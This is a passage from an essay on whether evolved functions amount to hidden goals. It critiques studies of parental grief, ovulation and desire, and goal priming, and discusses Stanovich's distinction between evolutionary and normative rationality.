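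This evidence is better than the laboratory studies in one respect, because the couple using contraception must know that sex is unlikely to lead to conception, having arranged this themselves. It counts against the idea that they have sex in order to conceive, but leaves open what else they might want from it. To test whether they want to feel close to each other, for instance, we would have to look at what they do when sex stops making them feel close.

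If information about contraception could never affect a hidden goal, that goal would lead to the same behaviour as a desire for sex alone, so attributing it to the couple wouldn't help us predict anything more about them. This is a problem for anyone who defends hidden goals by saying that the unconscious part of the couple's minds doesn't know about the pill.

### Grief for children of different ages

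A 1989 study by the psychologists Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang seems to apply the test to parental love. They asked Canadian adults to imagine the deaths of children of various ages and to judge which deaths would cause a parent the most grief. The judged grief rose with the child's age until just before adolescence and then fell.

They compared this curve with one showing how reproductive value, roughly the number of children a person can still expect to have, changes with age. Reproductive value rises during childhood because some infants will die before they can have children. Suppose that in a foraging population 60 of every 100 newborns live to 15, and the survivors have four children on average. A newborn can then expect 2.4 children and a 15-year-old can expect four. If 99 of every 100 live to 15, as might happen in a rich country, and the survivors have 1.8 children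 on average, the figure is about 1.8 at both ages. So the childhood part of the curve is steep for foragers and nearly flat for modern Canadians.

In *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, Yudkowsky reports that the curve of parental grief by child's age had a correlation of 0.64 with the reproductive value of Canadians, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.92 with the reproductive value of the !Kung, a people of southern Africa who lived by hunting and gathering. He argues that if parents grieved over lost reproduction, even unconsciously, their grief would follow the figures for their own society. Instead, it more closely follows the figures for a way of life that their ancestors gave up long ago. He concludes that evolution shaped the grief but that the grief itself is not about reproduction, because parents "care about children for their own sake".

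The conclusion may well be true, but the study is weak support for it. Yudkowsky is impressed by a correlation of 0.92 in a study of 221 people, but the correlation is between two curves, each measured at only ten ages from one day to 50 years, so the number of people matters much less than it would in an ordinary correlation. Curves that rise and then fall smoothly tend to match well whatever produces them. People may judge a ten-year-old's death to be worse than a newborn's because the parents have had ten years to get to know the child, and worse than a 50-year-old's because the child had most of a life still to come. That would also produce a curve with a peak in the middle, without involving reproduction.

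The choice of curves raises other doubts, since one foraging people may not be typical of our ancestors. Reproductive value also leaves out how much a child still depends on its parents, which should matter to any theory of how parental feelings evolved.

The participants were also imagining grief, and they were adults in general rather than bereaved parents. Yudkowsky defends the use of imagined grief because the prospect of grief makes a parent keep a child away from a river, and by the time the parent grieves, it is too late to protect that child. This is a good point about parents, but the participants were judging how other people would feel. *When a Child Dies* (Littlefield and Rushton, 1986) had used ratings by 263 bereaved parents. This avoids relying on imagined grief, but most bereaved parents have lost only one child, so comparing children of different ages means comparing different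 parents.

Even a perfect match with the !Kung would have more than one possible explanation. Parents might unconsciously estimate a child's chances of reproducing using outdated figures. Hanson made a related objection. If parents don't track modern reproductive value, we can rule out that they care about exactly that, but we can't conclude that they care only about the child for its own sake. They might respond to signs of health or promise without realising it.

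A more direct test would change what parents believe. Yudkowsky remarks that he would be very disturbed to learn that parents generally felt no grief for a child they believed to be sterile. If parents wanted descendants, learning that a daughter could never have children should greatly reduce their fear of losing her. That seems doubtful even without an experiment. Parents who hear such news are often sad for their daughter, and some are sad about the grandchildren they had hoped for, but they don't become less careful about her safety.

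### Desire around ovulation

The "good genes" example, which Buller used against evolutionary psychologists, raises two questions. The first is whether women's desires change around ovulation as the hypothesis predicts. The second is whether any such change happens because women want good genes for their children. *Does testosterone predict women's preference for facial masculinity?* (2019) sets out the hypothesis that around ovulation women should prefer men whose genes would benefit their offspring, and that at less fertile times they should pay more attention to men who would help raise the offspring. Many researchers have taken a masculine face or body as a sign of beneficial genes.

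The evidence that sexual desire itself rises around ovulation is fairly good. *Women's Estrus and Extended Sexuality* (2022) describes a study by Roney and Simmons in which 43 women rated their desire every day for up to two cycles and gave saliva samples on most days. Desire was higher when a woman's estradiol was high and lower when her progesterone was high, which together produced the rise around ovulation. The sample was small, although each woman supplied many days of data.

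In a larger study of related feelings, Schleifenbaum, Driebe and colleagues (2021) followed 872 women for 70 days and stated their main finding in the title, *Women feel more attractive before ovulation*. They compared 580 women who had natural cycles with a group made up mostly of women using hormonal contraceptives. But feeling attractive is not the same as preferring a particular kind of man, so the study doesn't directly test the good genes hypothesis.

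Findings about preferences are much less consistent. *The role of hormones in attraction and visual attention to facial masculinity* (2023) lists studies in which women liked masculine faces more when they were fertile, and others in which the cycle made no difference to how they rated masculine faces, bodies or beards. Some researchers thought that the effect depended on a woman's partner. In *Ovulatory Shifts in Women’s Attractions to Primary Partners and Other Men*, Larson, Pillsworth and Haselton (2012) asked 41 women how attracted they were to their partners and to other men, once on a day of low fertility and once just before ovulation. They then compared the answers with how attractive the partners were. Each woman reported only twice, so a few unusual days could affect the result considerably. The evidence is therefore weaker for a change in which men women want, the part of the hypothesis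 that depends most on good genes.

Even a reliable change in women's preferences would not show that they want good genes, because hormones could produce the change directly. To find out, we need to see whether a woman's desires change when she knows that sex couldn't give her a child, as in the case of Jane and her lover's vasectomy.

A comparison with women on hormonal contraceptives can't show whether conception is a goal, because the pill changes two things at once. A woman taking it knows that she is very unlikely to conceive, and it also suppresses ovulation and the hormonal changes that go with it. If her desires stop varying over the month, either change could be responsible. A better comparison would be with women who have natural cycles but whose partners have had vasectomies, or women who have had their tubes tied. They ovulate as before and know that they won't conceive. If their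 desires still change in the middle of the month, the hormones are enough to explain it. If the change disappeared only in women who knew they couldn't conceive, that would be surprising, and it would be the first good reason to think that conception was one of women's goals.

### Goals without awareness

Someone can pass the updating test without being able to say what their goal is. The test concerns what people do with information, so it should be able to reveal an unconscious goal if there is one.

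Psychologists once thought they had a simple way to produce such goals. In 2001 John Bargh and his colleagues gave people a word-search puzzle, which for some of them included words such as "win" and "achieve". Those people found more words in later puzzles than the others did, apparently without realising that the first puzzle had affected them. The researchers concluded that the words had triggered a goal of doing well. In 2013 Christine Harris and her colleagues published two failed attempts to produce effects of this kind.

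Even a reliable effect would have been hard to interpret, because words like "achieve" might make people more alert without giving them a goal. The experimenters could have tested this by announcing halfway through that the puzzles had a misprint and nobody would score them. People who wanted to do well should then have lost interest, while people who were only more alert might have kept working at the same rate.

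The habit experiments gave a modest but sounder result. In the experiment with popcorn and M&Ms, de Wit and colleagues asked participants how automatic their key presses had felt. People who had trained for three days were more likely than the others to agree that they pressed "without having to consciously remember to", yet they cut back just as much on the snack they had filled up on. An action can therefore feel automatic and still depend on what the person wants. However, these people knew which key earned which snack and could have said so. They had stopped attending to their goal, but they still knew they had it.

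People can also know their goal without knowing why their action serves it. In an example of Butterfill's, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She has no doubt about her purpose, but she can't at first say why a kiss should console him. It might be the softness of her lips or the solidarity that a kiss expresses. In another example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. He might think she likes lilies, or that she likes being given flowers of any kind. If he buys roses instead after we tell him that she can't stand lilies, he was probably counting on her liking flowers in general.

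Butterfill points out that philosophers could agree on Ashwin's reason and still disagree about what makes it his. Some would say it is his reason because he believes it. Others, including Millikan, would say it is his reason because his action depends on it in order to work as it was selected to. Both sides expect him to buy the roses, so his buying them doesn't settle the dispute. We can use the test to find out which goals and reasons a person has, but not which theory of goals is right.

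The best candidates for unconscious goals are the ones that people sincerely deny, such as the dinner guest's wish for status. He says he sits next to the head of the institute because she is good company. Before he sits down, a colleague tells him that she resigned this morning and that the quiet man by the door will replace her. If he then sits with the quiet man, and makes similar choices at other dinners, his choice of seat depends on who has power, even though he still says he is choosing good company. One dinner wouldn't be enough evidence, because he may have had a question for whoever runs the institute, but we can check that by seeing where he sits when he has nothing to ask.

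## What a conflict implies about rationality, selfishness and honesty

People often judge a person by the evolved function of their behaviour. They may call the couple who use contraception irrational because contraception defeats the function of sex, or say that a mother who looks after her children is really selfish because her care spreads her genes. And if overconfidence evolved because it misleads others, an overconfident man may seem dishonest even when he believes what he says.

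### Goals that serve genes and goals that serve people

*Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) distinguishes two standards for judging whether behaviour is irrational. A commentary on it, *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans, 2001), calls them evolutionary and normative rationality. Behaviour meets the evolutionary standard if it helps to spread the person's genes. It meets the normative standard if it is a good way for the person to get what she wants, given what she has reason to believe.

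Keith Stanovich developed the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). The robots of the title are people, whom Dawkins called "survival machines". Stanovich argues that what spreads a person's genes can conflict with what the person wants, and that a rational person then does what she wants.

Prospect's *What drives the human*, a review of the book, uses contraception as an example. Suppose a couple in their early thirties have two children and could bring up two more in good health. Each child inherits half of each parent's genes, so two more children would double the number of copies of their genes that the couple pass on directly. But the couple want to sleep through the night, stay in their flat and go back to playing in a band, and after talking about it for a year they still don't want another child. Contraception is a serious mistake by the evolutionary standard but rational by Stanovich's.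 By his standard, the couple would be irrational to risk a pregnancy just to avoid a trip to the chemist.

Another couple have the same income and children of the same ages, but would love a large family. They still use contraception only because they have never got round to discussing it. Their use of contraception fails by both standards. Sex has the same function for both couples, so the function can't explain why only one couple is making a mistake.

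A person can also fail by his own standard while his evolved mechanisms work normally. Prospect's other example is someone who buys a chocolate bar against his better intentions. His appetite is working normally, but if he cares more about losing weight than about chocolate, he has acted irrationally.

The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2021) write in *Adaptationism* that nothing justifies using the methods of mathematicians, economists and philosophers to measure how rational human beings are. They accept that these methods are useful for problems our ancestors never faced, such as producing scientific knowledge.

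In 1978, researchers told 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. They then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. The answer is about 2%, assuming the test detects every real case, because among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive. Nearly half said 95%. But Cosmides and Tooby reported in 1996 that most people answer correctly if the problem describes numbers of people instead of percentages. They suggested that our ancestors learned how common things were by encountering them one at a time, so the mind evolved to work with counts.

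This is a good reason not to call the mind defective, but it doesn't help a patient who has an unnecessary operation because she wrongly thinks there is a 95% chance that she is ill. She wanted surgery only if she needed it, and her reasoning led her to act against that aim. According to Blackmore's review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, Stanovich complained that evolutionary psychologists often treat such errors as adaptations that served the genes. Even if they are right about where the errors come from, the patient would be better off without them.

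### Judging the goals that selection gave us

The couple's goals have an evolutionary history too. They want sleep because sleep kept their ancestors alive, and their love of music probably depends on evolved tastes and on customs learned from others. So it isn't obvious why following these goals should count as a rebellion. According to Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Robot's Rebellion* (2018), Stanovich saw this problem. He thought that efficiently pursuing whatever goals we have is only a "thin" kind of rationality, and that we also need to judge the goals themselves.

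He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to explain how we can do this. People have desires about their desires. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* gives the example of a heroin addict who wants the drug but would prefer not to want it. Frankfurt called someone a "wanton" if they have no such preferences and follow whichever desire is strongest. A rational person should try to make her desires match her preferences about them, which Stanovich, following Robert Nozick, calls rational integration.

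According to Scattered Thoughts, it is unclear what this integration amounts to, and we can only judge a goal by relying on other goals. The addict disapproves of his craving because he wants to keep his job and see his daughter, and those wants have causes too. Stanovich accepts this. He compares us to Otto Neurath's sailors, who have to repair their ship at sea and so stand on some planks while they replace others. Similarly, we can question any of our goals, but not all of them at once.

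I think this is the right reply, since a goal without any origin is not something anyone could have. -->
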